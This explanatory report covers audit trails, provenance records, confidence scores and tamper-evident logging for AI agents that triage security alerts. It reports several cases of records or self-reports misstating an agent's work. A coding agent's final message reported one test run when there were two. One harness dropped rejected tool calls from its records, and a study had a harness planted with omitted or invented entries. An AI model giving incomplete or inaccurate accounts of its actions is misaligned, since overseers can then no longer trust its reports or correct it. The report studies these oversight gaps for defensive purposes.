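# Audit trails and confidence scores for AI agents that make security decisions

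## How an AI agent reaches a security decision

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of its work is judging whether a suspicious event is an attack or something ordinary, and software companies now sell AI agents that make those judgements. These agents are systems built on language models, and they choose their own steps and use tools such as log searches. Some only advise SOC staff, while others act on their conclusions by closing the case, quarantining an email or disabling an employee's account.

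Vendors offer audit trails and confidence scores to make these decisions transparent. An audit trail is a time-ordered, protected record of the steps, evidence, settings and approvals behind a decision. A confidence score is a number or word for how likely the decision is to be right.

### Alerts, and why most of them are harmless

*The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides the work of every SOC into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the resulting alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real attacks. The data are mostly logs, the records computers keep of sign-ins, network connections and running programs. An alert is an automatic notice that something may be an attack. Triage means deciding whether to close each alert or investigate it further.

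Most of the work starts with alerts. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that alerts from security software on laptops and servers trigger a response in 86% of respondents' security operations centers (SOCs). Automated alerts from a SIEM, a system that gathers logs from many sources and checks them against rules, trigger a response in 78%, and reports from users do so in 77%.

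*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes triage in a university SOC where researchers took jobs as entry-level analysts. Students there do the first round of triage. A student claims an alert from the queue, reads its details, looks up the addresses and domains in several unconnected tools, and writes down the findings. The student then either closes the alert or passes it to a more senior analyst, who has wider access and knows the network better. The students often relied on unwritten rules of thumb.

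Most alerts turn out to be harmless because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, which often resembles an attack. An administrator who copies a large database at night leaves much the same traces as a thief. People who write detection rules usually make them broad, because a missed intrusion can do far more harm than fifteen wasted minutes. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), a vendor's opinion article, describes a typical case in which suspicious activity on a company's cloud machine account came from a residential internet address that belonged to a workspace employees shared.

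There are few good measurements of the share of alerts that are harmless. Banstola and colleagues state that most alerts are false alarms, but they cite earlier work for this rather than their own count. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025) reports a figure from Microsoft for one kind of alert: 90% of the emails that employees report as phishing are harmless, and an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to establish that. The number of alerts is easier to document. In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, Fuchs (2026) writes that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. The alternative to an agent's investigation is therefore often no investigation, rather than a careful one by a human.

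Triage can produce a false positive, which is a harmless event judged malicious, or a false negative, which is a real attack judged benign. How often each can occur depends on the base rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks. If 10 in 1,000 alerts come from attacks, the base rate is 1%. By Microsoft's figure, the base rate for reported emails is about 10%.

The labels "true positive" and "false positive" do not fit every alert, and products define them differently. A Google Cloud discussion of alert labelling gives the example of a penetration test, in which a company hires outsiders to attack its own systems. The attack traffic is real but nobody means harm, so neither label fits well. When Google Cloud introduced its triage agent, it defined "True Positive" as a finding that the evidence warrants further human review, which is a weaker claim than that an attack took place. Anyone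 checking whether an agent was right needs to know which definition it used.

### From fixed rules to agents

A detection rule is a condition that someone wrote in advance. For example, a rule might raise an alert when one account signs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time between sign-ins. The same input always produces the same output. In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, a field technology chief at the software company Splunk recalls that when this older kind of automation failed, the cause was usually clear. A rule had misfired, a configuration needed adjusting or a data source was missing.

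A classifier replaces the written condition with a pattern learned from labelled examples. It takes a fixed set of features, such as the sender, links and wording of an email, and returns a label or a score. It can handle cases that no written rule covers, but it uses only the features it receives.

An agent can gather information beyond what the alert contains. It reads the alert, plans what to check and makes a tool call, which is a request to another program together with the result that comes back. The agent uses the result to decide what to request next. After one or more rounds, it gives a verdict, which is its judgement of the alert, such as "malicious" or "benign".

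Banstola and colleagues print one such investigation in full. The alert said that a machine on the network had exchanged encrypted traffic with an outside address, in a pattern that matched a known backdoor. The agent proceeded as follows:

1. It searched the network logs for traffic between the two addresses and found some.
2. It queried VirusTotal, a service that pools the findings of many antivirus engines. Of 95 engines, 17 flagged the outside domain and none flagged the address itself.
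3. It searched a second set of logs for the internal address of the machine.
4. It looked up which device had held that internal address at the time.
5. It looked up the device's owner in the organisation's directory.
6. It wrote a report which concluded that attackers had probably compromised the machine, and which recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

The agent retrieves facts in steps 1 to 5 and makes a judgement in step 6. Its report calls the domain a "confirmed" control server for the backdoor based on 17 detections out of 95. The paper presents the case as a success, and the conclusion may well be correct, but another analyst with the same results could have written "suspected". In this system, a person reviews the report before anyone acts on it.

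The researchers also timed themselves on eight alerts, working each one both by hand and with the agent. The manual work took about 105 minutes in total and the assisted work about 68, a little over a third less (they report an average reduction of about 40%). The trial was small, and the people who used the agent had also built it.

Commercial agents follow a similar process, but faster. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent by default waits five minutes after an alert so that late events can arrive, then takes 60 seconds on average and at most 20 minutes. It first reads the alert's details and looks for activity that is clearly benign. If it rates the risk as low, it stops there, so an attack that looks harmless at first glance never reaches the deeper searches. If it rates the risk higher, it checks files and addresses against threat intelligence,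 looks up when the organisation first saw them, and reconstructs which program started which. It then looks for gaps in its findings, makes a new plan and searches again. The analyst receives a verdict, a confidence level, a written explanation and a timeline of the steps.

### An invented example: Lisbon and Singapore

In this invented example, an employee's account signs in from Lisbon and, 40 minutes later, from Singapore, nearly 12,000 kilometres away. No aircraft can fly that far in that time, so a detection rule raises an alert. An agent picks up the alert and makes four tool calls.

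| What the agent checks | What comes back | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in log | Both sign-ins succeeded, with the password and a code from the employee's phone | A thief with only the password would have failed |
| Company VPN addresses | The Singapore address is on the list | A VPN relays an employee's traffic through a company server, so the sign-in appears to come from wherever the server stands |
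| Device identity | The same registered laptop both times | A stranger would normally use another machine |
| Mailbox rules | No new rules | Intruders often add a rule that forwards or hides mail |

The agent returns "benign, 92% confident" and closes the alert without anyone looking at the case. The 92% might be the language model's own estimate or the result of a separate calculation.

The verdict is reasonable but could be wrong. An attacker who controls the employee's laptop and has not yet changed the mailbox rules would produce the same four results. The verdict would then be a false negative, and the attacker would keep reading the mail while the SOC's queue showed the alert as closed.

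Suppose instead that the list of VPN addresses is out of date. The agent does not find the Singapore address on it, judges the sign-in malicious and disables the account. Unlike the false negative, which nobody reports, this false positive comes to light within minutes, because the employee can no longer work and rings the help desk.

### What agents decide without a person in late 2026

Closing alerts is the decision that vendors most readily leave to the agent. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Security Alert Triage Agent starts automatically when a relevant alert appears. The agent labels an alert a false positive and resolves it if it judges the alert to be a false alarm, but leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the alert malicious. Analysts therefore focus on the alerts that the agent considers dangerous, while any malicious alert that it mistakes for a false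 alarm is among those it has resolved.

The range of alerts the agent can handle has grown quickly. In May 2026, the documentation listed user-reported emails as the only fully released category. Cloud alerts and three kinds of identity alert were in preview, but those three did not include sign-ins from two distant places. In November, Microsoft (2026) claimed that the agent could triage about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, but this figure does not measure how many it triages correctly. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) reports that security teams must still approve high-impact actions in the agent's wider platform.

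Google lets the customer decide what follows from a verdict. Its agent can sit inside a playbook, a scripted sequence of response steps, and the script can branch on the verdict and the confidence level. The example in Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* has these branches:

- A false positive with high confidence closes the alert.
- A false positive with low or medium confidence goes to an analyst.
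- A true positive leads to remediation, such as isolating a machine or blocking a user.

The confidence level determines whether a person sees an apparently harmless alert. The third branch in the example has no confidence condition, even though it blocks a user, which is more disruptive. A customer could add a condition or require approval. TechInformed noted that Google's announcement gave no false-positive rates and no detailed criteria for when containment needs human approval.

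Some products are designed to act without human approval. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent, released in July, that contains "high-confidence" identity threats on its own. If such an agent had judged the sign-in in the Lisbon case malicious, it might have locked the employee out.

The number of SOCs that use agents in this way is uncertain. The broadest survey, from the training institute SANS (2026), had commercial sponsors and drew on 444 practitioners. It found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, while only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The question covered AI tools in general, so an analyst pasting a log into a chatbot counts as use, and so does an agent closing alerts.

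The figures for agents in particular come from Strike48, a startup that sells them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports Strike48's poll of 534 security and IT leaders, 74% of whom said they had deployed agents in their SOC. 30% let agents act with high or full autonomy, 23% let them act within defined boundaries, and the remaining 47% have people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. Strike48 compares the 74% with 36% in May, but its earlier report, *The State of Agentic Security 2026* (2026), had only 100 respondents, so part of the rise may come from a different sample. The percentages also measure the share of teams, not alerts, and a team that reports high autonomy may allow it only for phishing emails.

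AI is widely used in SOCs, but most have not yet got good value from it. The Hacker News (2026) reports an early 2026 survey of roughly 200 SOCs by SOC-CMM, a scheme for rating SOC maturity. About 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and the other 71% said some value or none.

### The two claims

In 2025 Google Cloud promised that its triage agent would provide a "fully transparent audit log" of its evidence, reasoning and decisions. In the Strike48 poll, 53% of leaders named a full audit trail among their requirements for trusting an agent to act alone, second only to proven accuracy in their own environment. The Splunk executive in TechRadar says leaders care because an AI system does not answer to a board or a regulator, so the organisation has to, usually through its chief information security officer. The first claim made for the audit trail is therefore that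 it makes someone answerable for the decision. If the Singapore sign-in was an intruder, a manager, customer or regulator should be able to use the trail to find out why the agent closed the alert and to hold a particular person or company to account for it.

The second claim is about the score, which Google Cloud's introduction of the agent says "quantifies the certainty of the agent's outcome" on the available evidence. Elastic's *What is an agentic security operations platform?*, a vendor's guide for buyers, makes the analyst responsible for validating the agent's logic, judging its confidence level and approving the action. Both descriptions assume that people can use the score to decide when to rely on the agent and when to check its work. If that is right, an analyst can reasonably leave the Lisbon alert closed at 92% but should open it at 60%.

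## What a decision-chain audit trail records

An audit trail of an agent's decision can draw on four kinds of material that people often confuse. The sign-ins from Lisbon and Singapore illustrate each of them:

- An **event log** lists what happened on a system and when. The identity system's log contains the two sign-ins, and the alert queue's log contains the closure. Neither gives a reason for it.
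- An **execution trace** lists the agent's own steps in order. The agent searched the sign-in log, then the VPN list, the device register and the mailbox rules.
- **Provenance** links each claim to the evidence it rests on. The claim that the employee was using the company VPN rests on a match between the Singapore address and the VPN list.
- An **explanation** is a text about the decision, such as "Benign: the employee connected through the company VPN from their usual laptop." The agent's rationale, meaning the reasons it writes down for its verdict, is an explanation.

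Provenance is the hardest of these to record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from a step that merely influenced it. In the backdoor investigation that Banstola and colleagues published, for example, a reviewer can trace the claim of a "confirmed" control server to the VirusTotal result, but that result is too weak to confirm it.

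The survey also sorts links by source, as "instrumented", "declared" or "inferred". The software that runs the agent records instrumented links automatically, for example that the mailbox search returned an empty list. The agent itself states declared links, for example by writing that it relied on the VPN list. A person or another model works out inferred links afterwards.

The link between the VPN match and the Lisbon verdict is inferred. To establish whether the verdict depended on the match, someone has to rerun the agent without the match and see whether the verdict changes, because more detailed logging cannot show this. Wang and colleagues therefore advise organisations to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on the means to rerun the agent and on people who judge whether the evidence supports the claims.

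### The record of the Lisbon sign-in, field by field

A full record of the invented case might contain the entries below. Times are in UTC.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer could not check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 09:42, impossible-travel rule, version 7: one account, Lisbon at 09:01, Singapore at 09:41 | Whether the agent investigated the right event |
| Versions | Exact model release, version 12 of the agent's instructions, version 3 of each search tool | Whether a change of model, instructions or tools explains a different verdict on a similar alert |
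| Identity and permissions | The agent's own service account, which may read sign-ins, devices and mailbox rules and may close alerts | Whether the agent could see what it searched for, and whether it had the right to act |
| Tool call 1 | Query: all sign-ins by this account, 09:00 to 09:45. Result: two successes, each with password and phone code | Whether a failed attempt came first |
| Tool call 2 | Query: the Singapore address in the VPN list. Result: match; someone last updated the list on Friday | Whether the list was current |
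| Tool call 3 | Query: device identity for both sign-ins. Result: the same registered laptop | Whether the agent compared device identities or only device names |
| Tool call 4 | Query: mailbox rules created since 09:00. Result: none | Which period the search covered |
| Intermediate conclusions | After call 2: "The distance is an effect of the VPN" | Where the investigation turned towards "benign" |
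| Failed or empty searches | Call 4 finished without error and found nothing; no call failed | Whether "nothing found" means that nothing was there |
| Rationale | "VPN address, usual laptop, second factor passed, no new mail rules" | Which reasons the agent gave, and whether the results bear them out |
| Score | 92%, with the method that produced it | Whether the number came from the language model or from a separate calculation |
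| Policy | "Close identity alerts judged benign at 90% or more", version 4, with the SOC manager's approval | Why the agent could close the alert alone, and who allowed it |
| Human approval or override | None required, none given | Whether anyone looked at the case |
| Outcome | Alert closed at 09:44; no correction since | What the agent did, and whether the verdict held up |

The exact query matters as much as the result. The mailbox search covers rules created since 09:00, so it would miss a forwarding rule that an intruder set up the previous evening. A reviewer can see this from the query but not from a summary such as "no suspicious mailbox rules".

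An empty result can also mean that the mailbox has no new rules, that the search stopped early without an error message, or that the agent's account lacks permission to read that mailbox. The reviewer needs the completion status and the list of permissions to tell these apart.

No person handled this alert, and the only human decision in the record is the SOC manager's approval of the policy, recorded in the policy field. If the Singapore sign-in came from an intruder, the manager's choice of 90% needs explaining as much as the agent's reasoning does.

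The outcome is the field most likely to stay incomplete. Software can record a closure immediately, but no one can record a false negative until it is discovered. Until then, a missed intrusion has the same record as a correct closure.

Past records can also help people judge new cases. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, guidance for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends storing each decision with its score. Software can then show a reviewer similar earlier decisions and flag a score far from the average. For high-risk actions that need permission, AWS considers the agent's own score less useful, because an agent would not propose an action it had rated as wrong. It recommends showing the approver the results of independent checks instead, such as which policy test the action passed and when. The approval entry should therefore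 include what the approver saw, since an entry with only "approved at 10:15" does not show whether the approver had any independent evidence.

### Joining technical events to approvals

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for recording human decisions. It opens with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank's compliance team needs to know which version of the model was running, which instructions it had and who approved its release. In many organisations, according to the paper, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

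Their trail covers the whole life of a system, from the choice of a model through training, testing and release to monitoring and incidents. It has three layers:

1. **Capture.** Small pieces of code called emitters sit inside the tools that engineers already use. Each one writes an entry when something happens, such as a release or a change of instructions. People enter their own decisions through a short form.
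2. **Store.** The entries go into an append-only store, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones and links the entries so that tampering shows.
3. **Use.** An auditor's interface filters the entries by model, dataset or deployment and puts them in order. An auditor can find out, for example, whether a change went live before or after its approval.

The audit trail has three types of entry for human decisions. An approval authorises something, such as a release or a wider rollout. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that testing is complete. Each entry names the person responsible, gives their reasons, states what the decision covers and refers to supporting documents. An organisation can then base rules on these entries, such as requiring an approval before every release.

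In the Lisbon case, such a trail would contain the approval of the 90% policy and any waiver behind it, such as one from the SOC manager letting the agent handle identity alerts before anyone finished testing it on them. It might not contain the mailbox search, because for single requests to a model, Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes (short fingerprints computed from a text) and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people may open. Their trail would document how the agent got the authority to close the alert, but a reviewer would need the fuller logs to learn how it used that authority at 09:42.

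The authors built a small open-source Python library to show that engineers can add such a trail with few changes to existing code. They did not test it with auditors, and they leave open whether auditors would use the data and whether having a trail changes anyone's behaviour. They also note that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If a SOC changes the agent's instructions on Monday and misses two intrusions on Tuesday, the entries alone do not show that the change caused the misses.

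### Working back from a claim to its evidence

A reviewer of a single case seldom wants to read every step from the beginning. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, argue that reviewers usually start from a claim and ask what supports it, and that a plain list of events forces them to reconstruct the answer by hand. Their system runs beside an agent, copies its session and builds a graph in three layers:

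1. **Trace Records** are the messages, tool calls and results. Ordinary software extracts them by fixed rules.
2. **Evidence Nodes** group the records into units, such as a command together with its output. Files, tables and plots get nodes of their own.
3. **Workflow Nodes** group the evidence into phases, such as planning, inspecting, validating and making a final claim.

Six types of arrow connect the nodes. One item can frame, use, produce, inform or support another, and a "checked_by" arrow leads from a result to the test that checked it. In the Lisbon case, "supports" arrows would run from the VPN match and the laptop's identity to the verdict. A reviewer could start at the "benign" verdict, follow an arrow back and open the original search result.

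Kim and colleagues tried the system on two sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, neither of which concerned security. In the first, the agent analysed hourly air-quality readings. The system's graph linked the reported daily pattern back through a plot and tables to the script that made them, and it included the script's failed first run and repair. In the second, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. Its final message reported one passing test run, although there had been two. The first covered the function's main behaviour, and the second covered a later fix for missing nodes. The system's graph recorded the runs separately, so a reviewer could see which test backed which part of the work.

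These are demonstrations by the system's own designers. No reviewers took part in an experiment, so it is unknown whether the graph helps people find more errors or find them faster.

A second difficulty is that a language model builds everything above the Trace Records, deciding which records belong together and what supports what. Kim and colleagues warn that these choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. An arrow from the empty mailbox search to "benign" would be one model's opinion about another model's evidence. The interface therefore keeps the original records available, and Kim and colleagues describe the graph as an aid to review rather than a source of truth.

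### What the provenance survey found missing

LEDGER covers part of a larger problem that Wang and colleagues described in a June 2026 survey. They found that few systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as checking claims, enforcing safety rules and repairing errors. Systems that check claims against sources mostly ignore tool calls, while those that block unsafe tool calls often do not check whether the evidence supports the claims. Published descriptions of the systems also seldom mention protecting the records from later changes.

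The third gap is that none of the 25 sets of benchmarks the survey lists for agents and related systems tests the complete chain, from evidence and tool results to the final action and its repair. There is also no agreed way to measure how complete a trace is. Missing steps leave no record, so to detect them a tester would need a second system, known to log everything, as a reference. Buyers therefore have no standard test for checking a vendor's promise of a "full" audit trail.

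It is even harder to measure whether the recorded links are correct, because reasonable people can disagree about them. One analyst might count the mailbox search as a reason for the Lisbon verdict, while another might call it a formality that came after the question was settled. Wang and colleagues suggest several ways to score such cases, such as giving less weight to links that annotators disagree on, but researchers have not agreed on one.

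The survey started with 15 works and followed citations from there, and no second person independently checked the coding. Of the 71 works it covers, 17 had not been peer reviewed, and many of those are about monitoring agents, where the survey reports its sharpest gaps. Its findings describe what these works lack, and other systems may do better.

### What existing tools capture

Engineers often monitor software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation such as a model call or a search. Two OpenTelemetry documents, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, define field names so that different tools can read the same record. These conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in a vendor's blog post, *OpenTelemetry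 GenAI Conventions*, that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August.

The versions from before the move treat the parts of an agent's record as follows:

| Part of the record | Treatment in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Model that the software requested | Required if available |
| Model that actually answered | Recommended |
| Agent's name and version | Required if available |
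| Name of the tool | Recommended |
| Query sent to the tool, and its result | Only if the user opts in |
| Instructions, prompts and model outputs | Only if the user opts in |
| Verdict, policy, human approval | No field in the lists for model calls and tool calls |

With the default settings, a trace of the Lisbon case would contain the names of four tools and a model, but not the Singapore address, the VPN match or the empty mailbox result. A reviewer could see that the agent looked at mailbox rules, but not what it asked or found. Opting in would record most of the missing details, and a SOC would have to add its own fields for the policy and the approval.

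OpenTelemetry does have a field for a score, but defines it as the score that an "evaluator" returns, which is a grade that a separate check gives the output. A SOC that stored the agent's 92% confidence in its verdict there would mix two different quantities.

Products for SOCs are designed around what an analyst wants to see. Google Cloud's triage agent, for example, provides its verdict, score and rationale, along with a timeline of its execution. A reviewer who reads a timeline entry such as "checked mailbox rules" would still not know what period the agent searched, what permissions it had or which version of its instructions it used. A buyer therefore needs to ask whether the product also stores these details and lets the customer export them.

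### Replaying a record and reproducing a decision

Replaying a record means stepping through the stored queries, results and outputs without running the agent, so the sequence is the same every time. Reproducing a decision means giving the agent the same alert again and checking whether it reaches the same verdict. (Wang and colleagues also call some of these reruns "replay".) A good record can always be replayed, but reproducing the decision can fail for several reasons even if the record is perfect.

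One reason is that language models usually sample, meaning they pick each next piece of text at random according to probabilities they compute. Engineers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, or fix the starting point of the random choices with a number called a seed. But the OpenTelemetry conventions describe requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". The agent could judge the Lisbon alert benign on Monday and malicious on Tuesday from the same evidence.

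A single rerun therefore proves little. If nine out of ten reruns end in "benign", the original verdict was typical of the agent. If only five do, the verdict was close to a coin toss, which the SOC could not have learned from the original record. Neither result shows whether an intruder was in the account.

The model may also have changed. Software often requests a model by a general name, and the provider answers with a particular release. The conventions have separate fields for the requested name and the release that answered, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples. If the trail contains only the general name, a reviewer cannot tell which release evaluated the alert. Even if the trail includes the exact name, the provider may have withdrawn that release before the review.

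The data also change. A month later, the VPN list has new addresses, the SOC may have deleted the old sign-in logs, and the mailbox has different rules. A reviewer can avoid this problem by giving the agent the recorded tool results instead of letting it run live searches. If the verdict then differs, changed data cannot be the cause. The reviewer can also remove the VPN match from the recorded results and see whether the verdict is still "benign", but has to run each version several times because sampling can change the agent's output. Replay fails if the agent makes a query that it did not make the first time, because the record contains no result for it.

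### The costs of full recording

If an agent makes five model calls and four tool calls for each alert, the 3,000 alerts a day that Fuchs gives for enterprises would produce 27,000 entries a day, or nearly 10 million a year. Ojewale and colleagues expect trails of this size to need software that summarises entries and picks out anomalies, since nobody could read them all. This software adds a layer of interpretation that may be wrong.

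The entries for model calls are also long, because the software normally sends the model the whole conversation so far with every call. A complete record of each input therefore repeats all the earlier ones. If each step adds one unit of text, the inputs for five steps total 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units, of which only 5 are new. For 50 steps, the total is 1,275 units, of which only 50 are new. A system can avoid most of this repetition by storing each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards.

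Privacy is a harder problem than storage. The Lisbon record contains an employee's whereabouts, device and mail settings, and the record of a reported phishing email could contain the whole message. Wang and colleagues add that traces can include passwords and confidential documents, so the trail itself can become a target for thieves. Ojewale and colleagues write that the existence of logs should not legitimise employers' surveillance of workers.

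OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, outputs and tool results by default for these reasons, and because operational staff and investigators may need different access rights. Where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the sensitive text separately and putting only a reference in the trace. A SOC can then let engineers see that a search took place but allow only investigators to open the result.

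Each saving removes something that a reviewer may need. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy of a search result matches the original, but nobody can recover the result from the hash. A reference is useless once someone has deleted the text it points to. If a SOC deletes tool results after 30 days and discovers the intrusion after 90, it will have the Lisbon verdict and the rationale but not the evidence for either.

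Full recording is easiest to justify for alerts that an agent closes alone, because nobody else checks the evidence at the time. If someone later has a reason to look, the sign-in logs and mailbox settings the agent relied on may be gone. Escalated alerts usually get a second look from an analyst, who can notice a missing or mistaken step. A SOC with a limited budget could therefore keep complete queries and results for the alerts its agent closes for as long as missed intrusions typically take to be discovered, and keep shorter records of the rest.

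## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

A reviewer of the Lisbon alert needs an audit trail with three properties. Completeness means that every relevant event has an entry. Integrity, the only one of the three that a "tamper-proof" log offers, means that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it. Truth at the source means that the entry was correct when the software wrote it.

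A record can have one of these properties without the others. If the agent made five searches and the trail contains only four, those four entries may still be accurate and unaltered. If the VPN list was out of date, the entry "match" may be an exact copy of what the tool returned and still be wrong about where the employee was. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a similar distinction from financial auditing, where auditors check separately that the recorded events happened and that every event has a record.

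### How a hash chain exposes a change

Integrity is the property that cryptography protects best. The basic tool is the hash, or fingerprint, of a text. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find a second text that has the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), entry_i)

H is the hash function, entry_i is the entry at position i, and h_i is its fingerprint. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0.

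In a toy example of the check, a function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds 13 times the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The fingerprint starts at 0, and each of the three entries is the number of results from a search. Suppose the VPN search found no match, so its entry is 0, but the agent closed the alert anyway. After the intrusion comes to light, someone changes that 0 to a 1 to make the closure look justified.

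| Search | Original entry | Stored fingerprint | Entry after the edit | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sign-ins found | 2 | 26 | 2 | 26 |
| 2. Matches in the VPN list | 0 | 82 | 1 | 95 |
| 3. New mailbox rules | 0 | 74 | 0 | 65 |

The check fails at entry 2, because 7 × 26 + 13 × 1 = 195, which gives 95 instead of the stored 82. If the editor also replaces the 82 with 95, the check fails at entry 3 instead. If the editor then replaces the 74 with 65, the whole chain passes. Anyone who can rewrite every fingerprint from the edited entry onwards can therefore hide the change, unless someone else has kept a copy of the old 74.

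Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, also includes a running number in each fingerprint, so the check shows whether a row is missing or altered. Its fingerprints cover digests of the sensitive text rather than the text itself, so a SOC could erase the employee's whereabouts when the retention period ends and still verify the chain.

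### Merkle trees, signatures and outside copies

Checking a chain from the start requires every entry in it. With a Merkle tree, an auditor can check one entry without the others. The software computes a fingerprint for each entry, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until a single one, the root, covers the whole batch.

With four entries, the tree has the fingerprints h1 to h4, then h12 and h34, and finally the root. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the batch, the SOC supplies the entry together with h4 and h12. The reviewer computes h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the root. Doubling the batch adds one fingerprint to the proof, so proving one entry among a day's 27,000 would take about 15. The SOC could show a customer's auditor the Lisbon closure without disclosing other employees' records.

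The tree also allows what *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) calls a consistency proof, which shows that a log has only grown, with no older entries removed or changed. In an example from *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015), a reviewer who kept the root of the first four entries needs only the combined fingerprint of entries 5 and 6 to check the root of all six.

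A digital signature ties a root to the holder of a particular secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. But the key holder can just as easily sign a false entry or a chain rebuilt from the beginning.

The remedy for a rebuilt chain is to give the latest root to an outside party, which is called anchoring. That party can be a timestamping service, which signs the root together with the time, or a public log or blockchain. The root is only a fingerprint, so the outside party learns nothing about the alerts. According to *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions against signed permissions, some officially recognised timestamps also carry a legal presumption of integrity in the EU.

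Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each layer adds. They tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial entries at ten different positions:

- The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits. It missed the edit to the last entry, because in their design each entry stores only its predecessor's fingerprint and the last entry has no successor.
- Merkle trees over batches of 100 entries exposed all ten edits.
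- Only anchored roots exposed a fork, which is a second version of the history that branches off from the original and is consistent in itself.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring the log on a cheap blockchain network every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries, or about 60 cents a day for 27,000 entries a day. At that volume, an intruder who takes over the log could still rewrite up to about five minutes of entries made since the last anchor. The researchers recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party, and consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

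### Why a valid chain can still mislead

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain can detect a record that is false from the start. They studied coding agents, not security agents. In these agents, software called a harness passes messages between the language model and its tools and also writes the record. The researchers modified one harness so that it left the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

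They also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model requested several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 records were misleading, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Automatic records can therefore have gaps even when no one intends to deceive.

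Careful reading is a poor substitute for an independent check. Dai and colleagues changed one passage in each of 115 records and gave them to 20 people, with three people reading each record. By majority vote, the readers correctly flagged 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. The language model that was best at telling the two apart correctly flagged 49% and wrongly flagged 5%.

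Zhao proves that no stronger seal can solve the problem of omissions. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails in March and logs both. Now suppose it also sends a third, unapproved email and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so any check that reads only the log must give the same answer. If that answer is "every email had approval", it is wrong in the second case. Signatures and anchors don't help, because they cover only the entries in the log.

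The proof also shows why the claim that every email was approved is easier to refute than to support. A single email in a reliable outside record refutes it if a complete list of approvals has no matching entry. To support the claim, an auditor needs outside records that would have revealed any unapproved email.

*Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the company that runs it. This can be true only for actions that pass through the software that writes the log, because an action that bypasses that software leaves no record to verify. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit and state that completeness is not a goal of their system.

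### Two gaps in Microsoft's audit logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot can open and summarise a company's files. Investigators use its audit log to find out who read what, although Copilot is not a security agent. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security-training company Pistachio, found that some requests led Copilot to use a file without the log showing it. He was testing his company's product at the time, and concluded that ordinary users could trigger the problem by chance.

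Korman's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* (Pistachio) calls the log "empty" in such cases. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025) describes the gap more narrowly, saying that the log had an event for the conversation but the event omitted the file's name. Either way, an investigator searching for the file name would find nothing.

Korman reported the problem at once. Microsoft told him on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Office 365 IT Pros then tried a similar request and found the file's details in the log. That test covered only the repaired version, so the evidence for the gap comes mainly from Korman and the security researcher Michael Bargury. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Bargury had described the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, a year before the fix.

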